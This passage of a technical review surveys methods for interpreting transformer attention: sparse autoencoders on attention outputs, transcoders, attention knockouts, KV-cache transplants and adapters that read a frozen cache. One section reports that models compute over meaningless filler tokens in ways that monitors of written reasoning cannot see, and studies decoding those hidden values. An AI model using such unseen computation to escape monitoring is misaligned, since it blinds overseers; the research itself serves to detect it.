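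*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) reaches a similar level of detail by decomposing the weights into components. In one head, which lowers the probability of the right name, the token "to" attends to "Mary". The paper attributes this to query components for prepositions and verbs and a key component for names, and removing these components shifts the attention. But a component for names doesn't explain why the head attends more to Mary than to John, and the paper acknowledges that some of its components are too broad. ACC++ has a different gap, because if a feed-forward layer wrote the signal, the trace stops there and doesn't show what led the layer to write it.

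## Sparse autoencoders applied to attention layers

A single head may be the wrong unit to explain, so researchers also train sparse autoencoders on the output of a whole attention layer and then check which heads each feature comes from. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) argued for this approach in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*.

### Training on the combined output of the heads

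At each token, Kissane and colleagues join the results of all heads in a layer into one long vector z, before the output matrix W_O mixes them. In GPT-2 small, 12 heads with 64 numbers each give 768 numbers. The autoencoder approximates this vector as

ẑ = Σₙ fₙ dₙ + b

where dₙ is a feature direction of length 1, fₙ is its activation, which can't be negative, and b is a constant offset. The usual loss is

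‖z − ẑ‖² + λ Σₙ fₙ

Here λ sets the balance between a close reconstruction and few active features. The directions have a fixed length because training could otherwise shrink the second term without changing the reconstruction, by making every dₙ longer and every fₙ smaller.

Kissane and colleagues stop short of W_O because each coordinate of z still belongs to a known head. They cut a feature direction into one slice per head, and take the length of a slice as a rough measure of how strongly that head writes the feature:

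share of head h = ‖dₙʰ‖ / Σₘ ‖dₙᵐ‖

Suppose a layer has two heads of two dimensions each, and a feature has the direction (0.48, 0.64, 0, 0.6). The first head's slice, (0.48, 0.64), has length 0.8, and the second's, (0, 0.6), has length 0.6. Dividing each length by their sum, 1.4, gives the heads shares of 0.57 and 0.43. W_O may stretch one head's slice more than the other's, so their shares of what reaches the residual stream may differ from these.

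The shares are the same for every text. To explain an activation on one particular text, Kissane and colleagues use the encoder, which is linear up to its final ReLU. If wₙʰ is the part of the encoder that reads head h, the input to the ReLU at token i is, apart from a constant,

Σₕ Σⱼ aʰᵢⱼ (wₙʰ · vʰⱼ)

Each term is one head's contribution from one token. The terms reflect the direction of a value vector as well as its length, which the weighted lengths of Kobayashi and colleagues did not, but the calculation still takes the attention weights as given.

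### Kinds of feature and how people judged them

Kissane and colleagues trained autoencoders on every layer of GPT-2 small, one layer of Gemma-2B and the second layer of a two-layer model called GELU-2L. Each autoencoder had a dictionary of between 16,384 and 49,152 features. On average, 3 to 21 features were active at a token in GPT-2 small, depending on the layer, and 90 in Gemma-2B.

Kissane and colleagues tested the reconstruction by replacing z with ẑ and measuring the model's prediction loss. For example, if deleting a layer's attention output raises the loss from 3.20 to 3.30, and using the reconstruction gives 3.22, the autoencoder has recovered 80% of the difference. The GPT-2 autoencoders recovered 76% to 99%, and the Gemma autoencoder recovered 75%. Kissane and colleagues warn that deleting the output entirely is a harsh baseline, which makes the autoencoder look better, and they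 advise reporting the raw losses too.

To assess interpretability, two of the researchers together inspected 30 random features from each autoencoder, excluding features that almost never activate. They looked at the 20 passages where a feature was most active, at random passages where it was less active, and at the tokens it promotes. They counted a feature as interpretable if they saw a clear pattern throughout. In GPT-2 small, 60% to 97% of features passed depending on the layer, with an average of 80%. In Gemma-2B, 66% passed. These figures are rough because the samples were small, and the 95% confidence interval for Gemma-2B is 47% to 83%. The raters were also judging their own autoencoders.

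Three families of features appeared in all the models: induction features, features for local context (such as being inside a question) and features for the broad topic (such as pets). One induction feature in GELU-2L activates when a token repeats and its first occurrence was followed by "board". It is inactive when other tokens repeat. It is also inactive after "the student ran her fingernails on a chalk", where the model predicts "board" without any repetition, but it activates if "chalkboard" appears earlier in the text. Kissane and colleagues found 68 places in a million tokens where the pattern occurred but the feature was inactive. They read all 68 and found that "board" was not a sensible prediction there, often because another repetition was a better match.

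The features also led to findings that were supported by experiments without the autoencoder. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5, heads 5.1 and 5.5, which had looked redundant. Most of head 5.1's top features involved repetitions of at least two tokens, as in completing "A B C … A B" with "C". On random repeated tokens, head 5.1's induction score rose from below 0.3 for one-token repeats to above 0.7 for longer ones, whereas head 5.5 already scored 0.7 on one-token repeats. When Kissane and colleagues replaced the "A" just before the second "B" in real text, head 5.1's score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43.

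Earlier work on indirect object identification had found that induction heads pass on some signal about the position of the repeated name, but had not identified the signal. The autoencoder features suggested that the signal records whether the name came before or after "and". Kissane and colleagues tested this by replacing the outputs of the two induction layers at the repeated name with outputs from other prompts. When those prompts had different names and extra filler text but kept the name on the same side of "and", the model retained 93% of its preference for the right name. When the only change was from "and" to "alongside", it retained 43%. The "second item in a pair" signals that ACC++ found in the same model fit this result.

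### Attention superposition

A model can store more features than a vector has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. In attention superposition, a layer spreads one attentional behaviour over several heads, each of which also contributes to other behaviours. A single head's attention map therefore shows part of the behaviour mixed with parts of others.

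There is good evidence that heads do several things. Kissane and colleagues examined the ten features with the largest share in each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, and all ten were closely related in only 14 heads. They confirmed without the autoencoder that head 10.2 both copies digits and completes web addresses. Removing it damaged each task more than removing any other head in its layer.

Evidence that one behaviour spreads over several heads comes mainly from *Progress on Attention*, a 2025 Anthropic update by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, who ask readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting. The update's main evidence uses a multitoken transcoder, a tool that imitates one layer of a model in three steps.

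1. An encoder reads the residual stream at each token j, much as in an SAE, and gives each feature n an activation gₙ(j).
2. Each feature has a head loading vector hₙ, with one trained number per head. It combines the model's own attention maps A into a map for that feature, Pₙ = Σₖ hₙₖ Aᵏ + hₙ₀ I. The identity matrix I lets a feature stay at its own token.
3. The feature's strength at token i is Σⱼ Pₙ(i, j) gₙ(j). A decoder multiplies this by the feature's output direction and adds up all the features.

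Suppose a feature has activation 2 at "Two" in "Two old dogs" and 0 elsewhere. From "dogs", one head attends to "Two" with weight 0.665 and another with weight 0.1, and the feature's loadings on these heads are 0.6 and 0.3. The feature's own attention weight from "dogs" to "Two" is then 0.6 × 0.665 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.429, so its strength at "dogs" is 2 × 0.429 = 0.858. Loadings can also be negative, and many features subtracted the previous token from the current one, though Jermyn and colleagues don't know why.

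Training minimises the error in predicting the layer's output, with one penalty on the encoder's activations and another that keeps features from becoming permanently inactive. In a run with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model, many features had clear attention patterns. One attends to whatever breaks a pattern, such as a few 2s in a list of 1s. The induction features relied mainly on known induction heads and often had nearly identical loadings.

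Jermyn and colleagues then restricted each feature to a single head. For the same error, these transcoders usually needed two to four times as many active features as unrestricted ones, and the features more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated. The restriction should have made little difference if each behaviour belonged to a single head. They consider this moderate evidence for attention superposition.

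In a second experiment, one SAE trained on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs with the same error. This suggests that representations also extend across layers. A method that looks at a single layer, including the transcoder described above, would split such a representation.

### Reconstructing the attention pattern

A multitoken transcoder takes its attention maps from the model, so it can't explain how they arise, and its errors build up over several layers, as Kamath and colleagues found.

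Reconstructing attention maps proved harder. Jermyn and colleagues tried "QK diagonalization", which encodes queries and keys as separate features and lets each query feature interact with only one key feature. The softmax of the summed interactions should match the original map. With one-dimensional features, they struggled to reach a normalised error of about 0.25 while keeping the number of active features well below the head's dimension. Roughly a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more features didn't help. They suspected that a one-dimensional pair was too simple a unit and moved on to larger ones.

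They had also tried replacing a layer with a much wider one containing many simple heads. This produced some recognisable heads, but the results were messy, which they attribute to training difficulties. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) got further with a similar idea. Its replacement layer for Llama-3.1-8B has about 32,000 heads where the original has 32, with at most 128 active at each token. Each new head reads one direction from earlier tokens and writes one direction, and the layer is trained to match the original layer's output.

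He and colleagues estimate that about 25% of the learned heads correspond to behaviour spread over several original heads. For example, one learned head in Pythia-160M performs induction only for "you" and draws almost equally on two original induction heads. The learned heads scored about the same as SAEs on automated interpretability. In 24 comparisons, they did better in 6 and worse in 3, with no significant difference in the rest.

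An arithmetic example shows how finely attention heads can divide a task. At the end of "36+62=", three heads fetch the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 satisfies all three.

The heads are not fully independent, though. He et al. found that performance fell when they simplified the QK circuits, so they kept each circuit at its original size and shared it among 128 heads in the Llama model (64 in Pythia). Most of the new heads are never active.

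### Attention features as rules

The passages where an SAE feature is active give little evidence of what would switch it off. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) instead derived rules from the weights. They trained a separate SAE on each head of GPT-2 small and expressed its output features in terms of features at the layer's input. They described each interaction with two scores. The attention score of a query feature and a key feature is their contribution to where the head attends, and the value score of a key feature is how much it promotes the output feature when the head attends to it.

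If both are positive, the result is a skip-gram rule. For example, one feature in the first layer is active at "then" when "If" came earlier. Friedman and colleagues predict that a feature is active whenever at least one of its rules applies. They report that around 100 such rules describe a majority of features well, but that results are worse in later layers. The test was fairly easy because it compared each feature's strongest examples with random texts where the feature was inactive. They acknowledge that this makes false alarms less likely to show up.

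Absence rules reveal more, because they show how tokens compete in the softmax, which a list of feature pairs for one token leaves out. Another feature is active at "com" after "://" in a web address, but not if the address contains "twitter". The value score is 0.119 for "://" and −0.007 for "twitter", so "twitter" hardly lowers the feature's activation directly. But "twitter" has a higher attention score than "://", 0.097 against 0.079, so it draws attention weight away from "://". Adding such distracting words to real texts lowered the activation of first-layer features, and each additional copy, up to four, lowered it further.

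The paper's estimates for absence rules range from over a quarter of first-layer features to a majority of skip-gram features overall. Friedman and colleagues also found a few counting rules, such as one in which a feature becomes more active as "games" recurs. Because each SAE covers one head, none of these rules can describe a behaviour that several heads share.

### Training a model to attend less

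Another way to simplify the analysis is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* adds a gate to every attention weight:

oᵢ = Σⱼ gᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

where gᵢⱼ is 1 with probability σ(qᵢ · kⱼ) and 0 otherwise. Further training minimises the expected number of open gates while holding the prediction loss at or below a target. The pressure to close gates grows automatically while the model meets the target and eases when it doesn't. The gates act after the softmax, so the remaining weights need not sum to one, and a head with nothing to fetch can close every gate instead of attending to a sink.

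GPT-2 kept only 0.22% of its attention connections open, with a target loss of 3.50 compared with 3.48 originally. That is fewer than ten connections per head on the 64-token texts used for training. OLMo-7B kept 0.44% open, with a target loss of 2.29 compared with 2.25 originally.

The sparse models had much smaller circuits than the originals. When GPT-2 copied a string of letters, 9 heads accounted for 90% of its preference for the right answer in the sparse model, compared with 61 in the original. Across the tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. Finding which heads carry the links in an attribution graph took minutes instead of hours.

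These explanations describe the retrained model. It predicts text almost as well as the original and largely keeps its benchmark performance, but it may do so by different means. A circuit found in it is therefore a hypothesis about the original model and still needs testing there. This isn't a problem for someone who can deploy the sparse model itself.

### Decomposing the weights across heads

The weight components in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, such as the one for copula verbs, can extend over all the heads of a layer. Each component is a product of two vectors, one for what it reads and one for what it writes. The components are trained, with the model itself unchanged, so that only a few matter on any given token and removing any combination of the others barely changes the output. Some of those combinations are chosen adversarially to disrupt the output as much as possible.

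The model studied has four layers, six heads per layer and 67 million parameters. In its second attention layer, the largest query component and the largest key component have substantial weights in several heads, and their interaction favours nearby tokens in all of those heads. One head puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token and would normally be considered the only previous-token head. Removing the largest query component sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing other query components made no noticeable difference to the average.

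The same query component also interacts with a key component for punctuation, line breaks and some common words. That pair directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text, at different distances in different heads. The query component therefore contributes to two behaviours, each involving several heads. The heads with previous-token behaviour seem to fetch mostly different information, which might be why the model uses more than one, though the paper calls the evidence weak.

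This is direct causal evidence that heads share behaviours, but only in a very small model, and the decomposition is imperfect. Keeping only the components marked as important raises the prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the model had reached after about 12% of its training. Removing supposedly unimportant components can also change the output drastically, as happened when an adversary had 160 steps instead of 20 to choose which ones to remove. The paper avoids the term "attention superposition" for its finding because heads can share a behaviour even when a layer does not have more behaviours than heads.

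### Features and the routes between them

An SAE on the residual stream shows which features are present at a token, but not which of them came from other tokens or how. An attention map shows only the possible routes between tokens. Combining the two assumes that features found without regard to attention are the right ones to trace, which Jermyn and colleagues tested. They trained an encoder as an ordinary SAE, then trained a decoder that moved each of the encoder's features through a single head. The resulting features were often vague or mixed several meanings, and were harder to interpret than those of a single-head transcoder trained as a whole. Reconstruction was better only where few features were active and the error was high. What information a layer moves is therefore probably linked to where it moves that information, and a dictionary trained on single tokens can miss the units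 that attention carries.

Attention-output SAEs are still easier to train than the transcoder, because they need only one token's activations at a time, while the transcoder needs whole texts. But they show only where a feature arrives, whereas a transcoder feature can also be viewed where it starts. Jermyn and colleagues added attention-output features to attribution graphs, which located each transfer at a particular layer and token. They found this moderately useful, but less than they had expected, because the new features often resembled ones already in the graph or were easy to guess from them.

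## Finding what cached states carry by copying and blocking them

Attention maps and sparse autoencoders describe a normal run of the model. They can suggest that information moved from one token to another, but only an intervention can show that the answer depended on it. Researchers use two main interventions. In an attention knockout, they stop chosen tokens from attending to chosen others and measure how much worse the output becomes. In a cache transplant, they replace some cached keys and values with those from another text and check whether the output follows that text.

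### Blocking attention between chosen tokens

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, introduced attention knockout to study how models complete statements such as "Beats Music is owned by". To stop token i from attending to token j in a given layer, they set

sᵢⱼ = −∞

for every head in that layer, as the mask does for later tokens. Other tokens can still attend to j.

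The remaining weights must still sum to one, so a knockout also raises the weights of the tokens that aren't blocked. In the running example, "dogs" has weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 on "Two", "old" and itself, and the head's result is (0.755, 0.335). Blocking "Two" leaves scores of 1 and 0, so the weights become 0.731 and 0.269 and the result becomes (0.269, 1). Deleting only what "Two" contributed would have given (0.090, 0.335). The knockout therefore triples the second number, even though "Two" contributed nothing to it. A change in the output can come from the extra weight on other tokens as well as from the lost information. Blocking an attention sink is especially risky, because the weight that idle heads had placed on it moves to tokens that normally get very little.

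Geva and colleagues tested a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-J with 6 billion, using about 1,200 statements that each model completed correctly. They blocked attention from the last token either to the subject (such as "Beats Music") or to the other words. They did this in a window of neighbouring layers (nine of GPT-2's 48 and five of GPT-J's 28), which they moved through the model. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. They concluded that information about the relation (ownership, in the Beats Music example) reaches the last token first and is then used there to extract the answer from the subject.

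They applied the logit lens at the last token of the subject to see what information was there to fetch. In the upper layers, close to half of the 50 highest-scoring tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, and early feed-forward layers had supplied most of this information. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more at this position than feed-forward layers do, so the 2023 account doesn't hold for every model family.

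Blocking almost any connection across several layers may do some damage, so a knockout needs a comparison. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), which studies how models choose between labelled options, blocks ten kinds of connection in the same windows of four layers. These include connections from an option's marker to its own name and from the marker to the other options. If only one of these knockouts changes the choice, general damage is an unlikely explanation.

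A knockout that repairs an error is even better evidence, since random damage seldom produces right answers. *Back to the Question* (2026) blocks routes that may carry distracting information in models that read both images and text, then counts how many of the answers spoiled by the distraction become right again.

When a knockout has no effect, the information may have taken another route, for example from "Two" to "dogs" by way of "old". Geva and colleagues blocked attention only from the last token, so their results show when information reaches that token directly but don't identify everything the answer depends on.

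### Copying keys and values from another text

A knockout can show that a connection matters, but not what information passed through it. Transplanting cached states from another text can be more specific because the researcher chooses what that text contains.

1. Write two texts, a recipient and a donor, that differ in the information under study and lead to different answers.
2. Run the model on both texts and store both caches.
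3. At the chosen tokens, in some or all layers, overwrite the recipient's keys and values with the donor's.
4. Let the model continue from the mixed cache, and record whether it gives the recipient's answer, the donor's or neither.

When cached states are copied from one text to another, the two texts have to line up token by token, because cached keys usually include a rotation for their position. A name that takes two tokens instead of one would shift everything after it. In *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*, Wu and Shomali (2026) transplant the states of instructions such as "Swap the contents of Box F and Box B". Before each transplant, they check that the copied span has the same position in both texts. They also use single-token values.

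The choice of donor determines what the result means. Suppose the recipient text puts a needle in box F and a comb in box B, and the question is about box F. A matched donor has a different item in box F, such as a coin. If the copied states carry the contents of the box, "coin" should become more likely. But "coin" might also become more likely because states from another text disturb the model and make wrong answers in general more likely. Wu and Shomali therefore use mismatched and irrelevant donors as controls. A mismatched donor might have a spoon in box F, which gives no reason for "coin" to become more likely. An irrelevant donor might change only the contents of box B, which the question doesn't ask about. They also copy the recipient's own states back into its cache, which should change nothing, so any effect would point to a mistake in the procedure.

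They summarise the outcome as donor binding, the share of answers that follow the donor minus the share that follow the recipient. If 40% follow the donor, 35% follow the recipient and 25% follow neither, donor binding is 0.05. It would also be 0.05 if 5% followed the donor and the rest were nonsense, so the share that follow neither is worth reporting too.

Replacing the entire cache gives the cleanest results. Because of rounding, a model can produce slightly different caches for the same text depending on whether it processes the text in one pass or token by token. *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache* (2026) examines 24 cases in which the two caches led to different continuations. Transplanting the whole cache made the continuation follow the donor in all 24 cases, in both directions. This shows that the cause of the difference was in the cache, but not where in the cache it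 was.

Transplanting cached states in both directions can also test separately whether they are enough to produce a behaviour and whether the model needs them. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) took pairs of models of up to 8 billion parameters, one original and one fine-tuned for a new behaviour, ran both on the same prompt and exchanged their caches. When the fine-tuned model had learned to always answer in German, its cache made the original model answer in German too, and the original model's cache largely stopped the fine-tuned one from doing so. Skills such as extracting records in a fixed format mostly stayed with the fine-tuned weights, at least when only the prompt's cache was exchanged.

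### Computation over filler tokens

Transplants have been most informative when combined with other methods, as in recent work on filler tokens. These are meaningless tokens, such as a row of dots, that a researcher places between a question and its answer. Each dot can attend to the question, and the answer can attend to the dots, so the dots give the model extra positions at which to compute. Someone monitoring the model's written reasoning can't tell from the dots what it computed there. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on competition mathematics from 45% to 51% when the model had to answer without written reasoning. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 frontier models in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* and found gains of up to 13 percentage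 points, depending on the model and the filler.

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) studied what happens at filler positions in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. These open-weight models have 671 billion and about one trillion parameters, far more than the models in most studies of attention. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to about 72% on questions such as "What is the atomic number of silicon plus 62?" and from 31% to 61% on systems of simple equations. When the task was to add two atomic numbers, DeepSeek V3 improved only from 21% to 24%, while Kimi K2 improved from 27% to 36%. The benefit may be easy to miss on some tasks, since a commenter on the Redwood Research blog reported no significant gain with DeepSeek V3. Filler placed before the question didn't help, as expected, because the causal mask prevents it from attending to the question.

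Brauer and colleagues first looked at attention. Without filler, the answer position's attention to the question peaked at 15.8%, in layer 40. With filler, it fell to 3–4% in that layer, and the filler received 13% with ten filler tokens and 18% with a hundred. The filler positions themselves gave 5% to 12% of their attention to the question in the middle layers. This suggests a relay from the question through the filler to the answer, though attention weights alone can't confirm it. (The answer position gives most of its attention to the instructions and worked examples at the start of the prompt, which is why all these figures are small.)

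Next, they applied the logit lens at every layer and filler position. When the task was to add two atomic numbers, the first number was easiest to read at the first few dots and the second at later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both numbers were usually still readable but the sum was missing, so the model had apparently recalled both facts but failed to add them. After combining the readings from all positions, they found the sum among the two highest-scoring numbers in 22% of DeepSeek V3's correct answers and 2% of its wrong ones.

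The transplants tested whether the answer depends on the cached states of the filler dots. They used a version of DeepSeek V3 compressed to 4 bits per weight, and 500 pairs of questions that shared the added number but differed in the fact. For example, the recipient question might be the atomic number of silicon plus 62 (76), and the donor question the age at which Mozart died plus 62 (97). The transplant replaces only the recipient's filler states with the donor's, so the recipient's question stays in the cache. If the filler states carry Mozart's age, 97 should become more likely.

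With 100 dots, the donor's answer moved from rank 96 to rank 11 among all possible next tokens. The model gave the donor's answer outright in 13% of pairs. This rose to 22% for pairs where it had originally answered the donor's question correctly and the recipient's wrongly. Results were similar on the equation task, where the model has to compute values rather than recall them. Across 409 pairs, the donor's answer moved from rank 236 to rank 15. The model's answer changed in 35% of pairs but became the donor's answer in only 6.4%.

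Brauer and colleagues then tested which filler positions matter when the model adds two atomic numbers with 50 filler dots. The donor and recipient prompts shared one number and differed in the other. The researchers selected positions where, in more than 15% of examples, the logit lens had ranked the differing number above all other numbers in at least one layer. They copied the donor's states into the recipient at those positions, at all the other filler positions, or at every filler position. Before copying, the donor's answer ranked about 90th.

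| Number that differs | Filler positions copied | Places gained by donor's answer | Donor's answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | all 53 | 70 | 7.4% |
| First | 12 where the lens finds it | 65 | 4.4% |
| First | the other 41 | 12 | 0.0% |
| Second | all 53 | 58 | 2.8% |
| Second | 16 where the lens finds it | 49 | 1.1% |
| Second | the other 37 | 12 | 0.2% |

The logit lens had therefore identified the positions that matter, although it was not used to measure the effect. This is strong evidence about where the effect comes from, but weaker evidence that the transplant does more than disturb the model generally. The donor and recipient may hardly differ at the remaining positions, so copying those states would disturb little. A more direct test would be to check how far an unrelated number rises after the same transplant.

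### Recovering the hidden values without labels

A researcher who uses the logit lens this way has to know which number to look for. Brauer and colleagues also built a pipeline for cases where the number is unknown.

1. Record the residual stream at every layer and filler position.
2. Apply the logit lens in the second half of the layers, and subtract each token's average probability across all examples. This removes tokens that score highly whatever the question, such as formatting words.
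3. Add up the remaining scores over layers and positions, and keep the 50 highest-scoring tokens.
4. Give this list to another language model, the judge, which guesses what numbers or words the first model was processing. The judge doesn't see the question or the answer.

None of this needs training. On questions that the models answered correctly, the hidden value (or both values, when adding two atomic numbers) was among the top two tokens of the relevant kind in 35% to 85% of examples, depending on the model and task. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the better of two judges, recovery rose to between 82% and 94%. The judge helped most when DeepSeek V3 added two atomic numbers, raising recovery from 35% to 82%. It barely helped on the equations, whose random numbers and invented variable names give it no context.

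The judge's answers come from the hidden states, since its accuracy fell to about 1% or less when it received the list from a different question. It is less clear how much the judge reads from the list and how much it infers. When Brauer and colleagues kept only the numbers in DeepSeek V3's lists, accuracy on adding two atomic numbers fell to 36%. When they kept the words but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones, it fell to 39%. They conclude that the judge selects from candidates already on the list. But 39% is slightly higher than the accuracy from using the top two numbers without a judge. The lists contain names such as "boron", and a judge that knows chemistry can supply the atomic number itself. Part of the 82% therefore comes from the judge's inferences from names that the model had represented.

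Attention patterns suggested that the filler was a likely route, the logit lens read values from the residual stream there, and the transplants showed that the answer depended on states at those positions. The lens doesn't read the cached keys and values, which are projections of the residual stream and may leave some of it out. So a value could be readable at a dot while later tokens use something related to it, such as the name of the element.

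Brauer and colleagues limit their claim to tasks with a clear intermediate value that a single word or number can express. A model trained to hide its computation might be much harder to read. The 4-bit compression seems to matter little, since both atomic numbers were among the top ten in 63% of examples with the compressed DeepSeek V3 and 64% with the model at its original precision.

### Why partial swaps are hard to interpret

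A partial transplant creates a cache that no single text would produce. In the example above, the question still mentions silicon while the dots may carry Mozart's age, and the answer position can attend to both. The model may recompute the original answer from the question, or combine the conflicting information into an answer that belongs to neither text, so a full swap in 13% of pairs doesn't mean that the filler determines 13% of answers. Brauer and colleagues therefore also report ranks, which can show a shift towards the donor's answer even when the output stays the same.

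The effects of separate swaps also don't sum to the effect of a combined swap. For the first atomic number, copying the 12 selected positions gained 65 places and copying the other 41 gained 12, but copying all 53 gained only 70. The selected positions produce 93% of the full effect when copied alone, but the others produce 17%, more than the remaining 7%.

Swapping one token's cached keys and values can also understate that token's influence, because later tokens may already carry its information. In *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, Li (2026) gave models a rule such as "cancel an order only if its status is pending", along with an order whose status then changed. Li replaced the keys and values of the status word alone and measured how much of the correct change in the decision this produced, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. Llama-3.1-8B scored −0.028, so it still acted on the old status.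 Recomputing the cache for all the tokens after the status word gave a score of 1. Those tokens had attended to the old status during prefill, and the model had worked out what to do before it began to answer.

Li tested whether the later tokens held the conclusion or just a copy of the status by keeping the status the same and changing one word of the rule so that the right action flipped. Copying the later tokens' states transferred almost all of the change in the decision. In the Qwen3 and Llama models, copying eight well-chosen positions transferred 0.74 to 0.79 of the change, while copying eight random ones transferred at most 0.035. The contrast was weaker in Gemma-2 and Mistral, at 0.95 against 0.48, so the conclusion may be spread more widely in those models. When Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning before answering, replacing the status word alone was enough to change the decision,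 because the model went back to the status while reasoning.

The result can thus depend on which positions are copied. Loos and Eberle found that leaving out only the prompt's last token greatly reduced the transfer of some behaviours, such as the harmful answers of a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Copying more can also disrupt generation. On one task, giving fine-tuned models the original models' cache throughout generation caused 17% to 41% of outputs to collapse into repetition. Such a failure shows that the mixture doesn't work, but it is little evidence of what the replaced states contained.

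### When other components compensate

Another problem with knockouts is that later parts of the model can compensate for the change, as later heads did in the "Aunt Sally" example. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes the same thing for whole layers. Removing one attention layer made a later attention layer affect the output much more than before.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures self-repair by comparing a head's direct effect on the right token's logit with how much removing the head lowers that logit. If the head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have made up about 0.3. The logit can also fall by more than the direct effect, because later components that relied on the head work less well without it. The paper calls this downstream breakage.

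Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that components that seem to switch on as backups when another component is removed were already active and opposing its signal. Suppose one component adds 3 to the right answer's logit, and a later one responds to that signal by subtracting 1.5. Removing the first component also removes the response, so the logit falls by 1.5 instead of 3, which looks like a repair even though no component has switched on.

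Ahmad and colleagues tested this by gradually changing the signal that distinguishes true from false statements in four models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters. A backup should stay inactive until the signal drops below some level, whereas a counterweight should respond in proportion to the change. Of 81 later components they examined, 68 responded roughly in proportion, and 52 of these were counterweights. One neuron in Gemma-2 went from −2.1, opposing the right verdict, to +3.9 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the signal. This is good evidence for standing counterweights, but it doesn't show how common they are, because the researchers had picked components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity.

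Their scale also helps explain why different interventions on the same component can give different results. The normal signal is at +1, a signal with no difference between true and false is at 0, and the signal from the opposite statement is at −1. Swapping in the opposite statement therefore moves the signal twice as far as removing the difference does, and the counterweights also move twice as far. Setting a component to zero or to its average moves the signal to a point that varies between prompts. Effect sizes are hard to compare between experiments unless the researchers also report how far each one moved the signal.

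## Training a new reader for an unchanged cache

Knockouts and transplants show which cached states a model uses. If the cache holds information that the model never retrieves, removing or replacing it doesn't change the answer, so both methods miss it. Researchers can look for such information by leaving the cache unchanged and training another network to read it.

The question matters most for texts that describe changes. Suppose a text lists the contents of seven boxes and then adds "Remove the jar from Box 2". The model could update its record of the boxes as it reads, or it could work out the answer only when a question comes. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found that models do the second. They trained linear probes on the residual stream of CodeLlama-13B at the last token before the answer. Probes for whether an object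 was in the box in question reached nearly 0.9 accuracy, where chance is 0.5. Probes for which box each mentioned object was in stayed below 0.3, where chance is about 0.12. Linear probes also could not recover the updated contents of a box from the words that described the change, but the cache at those words may still hold information that another kind of reader could recover.

### A frozen writer and a trained reader

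Wu and Shomali tested this with prompts in three parts. Description lines such as "Box F has the needle" give the starting state, an operation line such as "Swap the contents of Box F and Box B" changes it, and a query asks what one box contains. The operation line names no item, but the model computes that line's keys and values after reading the descriptions, so they could hold information about the items.

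1. The unmodified model, called the writer, processes the descriptions and the operation line and fills the cache.
2. At the query and answer tokens, the same model runs with a small trainable adapter switched on. This is the reader.
3. An attention knockout hides every description line from the reader, which leaves the operation line as its only source of information about the boxes.
4. Training changes only the adapter. The writer recomputes the cache at every step with the adapter off.

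The adapter uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a rank-16 correction to each of the attention matrices W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. It acts only at the query and answer tokens, so it can't alter the cache entries it reads. If the trained reader answers better than chance, the information must have been recoverable from the unmodified cache.

In *Activated LoRA*, Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025) had already built adapters of this kind for practical use. They proved that the keys and values before the point of activation are identical to the base model's, so several adapters can check one conversation without recomputing its cache. Their adapter for detecting jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety rules) had an accuracy of 0.925, compared with 0.943 for an ordinary adapter that recomputes the whole cache. Without a mask like Wu and Shomali's, these adapters can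 attend to the whole conversation, so their results don't show which tokens hold the information.

The boxes task was run on Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with 32 sets of items and boxes. With the descriptions hidden, the untrained reader named the right item in at most 6% of cases. Trained readers did so in 75% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, the question and the training run.

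The untrained models could still read the operation line, so a faulty mask hiding that line does not explain the untrained reader's low score. With only the operation line visible, all three models named one of the swapped boxes in every case. When Wu and Shomali blocked that line as well, the rate fell to between 0.31 and 0.50, about what guessing would give.

The training might also have taught the adapter to do the task better in general. To test this, Wu and Shomali trained other adapters on the same examples in the same order, but with the descriptions visible. These adapters scored at most 0.25 when the descriptions were hidden at test time, so practice at answering was not enough, and the adapter had to be trained with the descriptions hidden.

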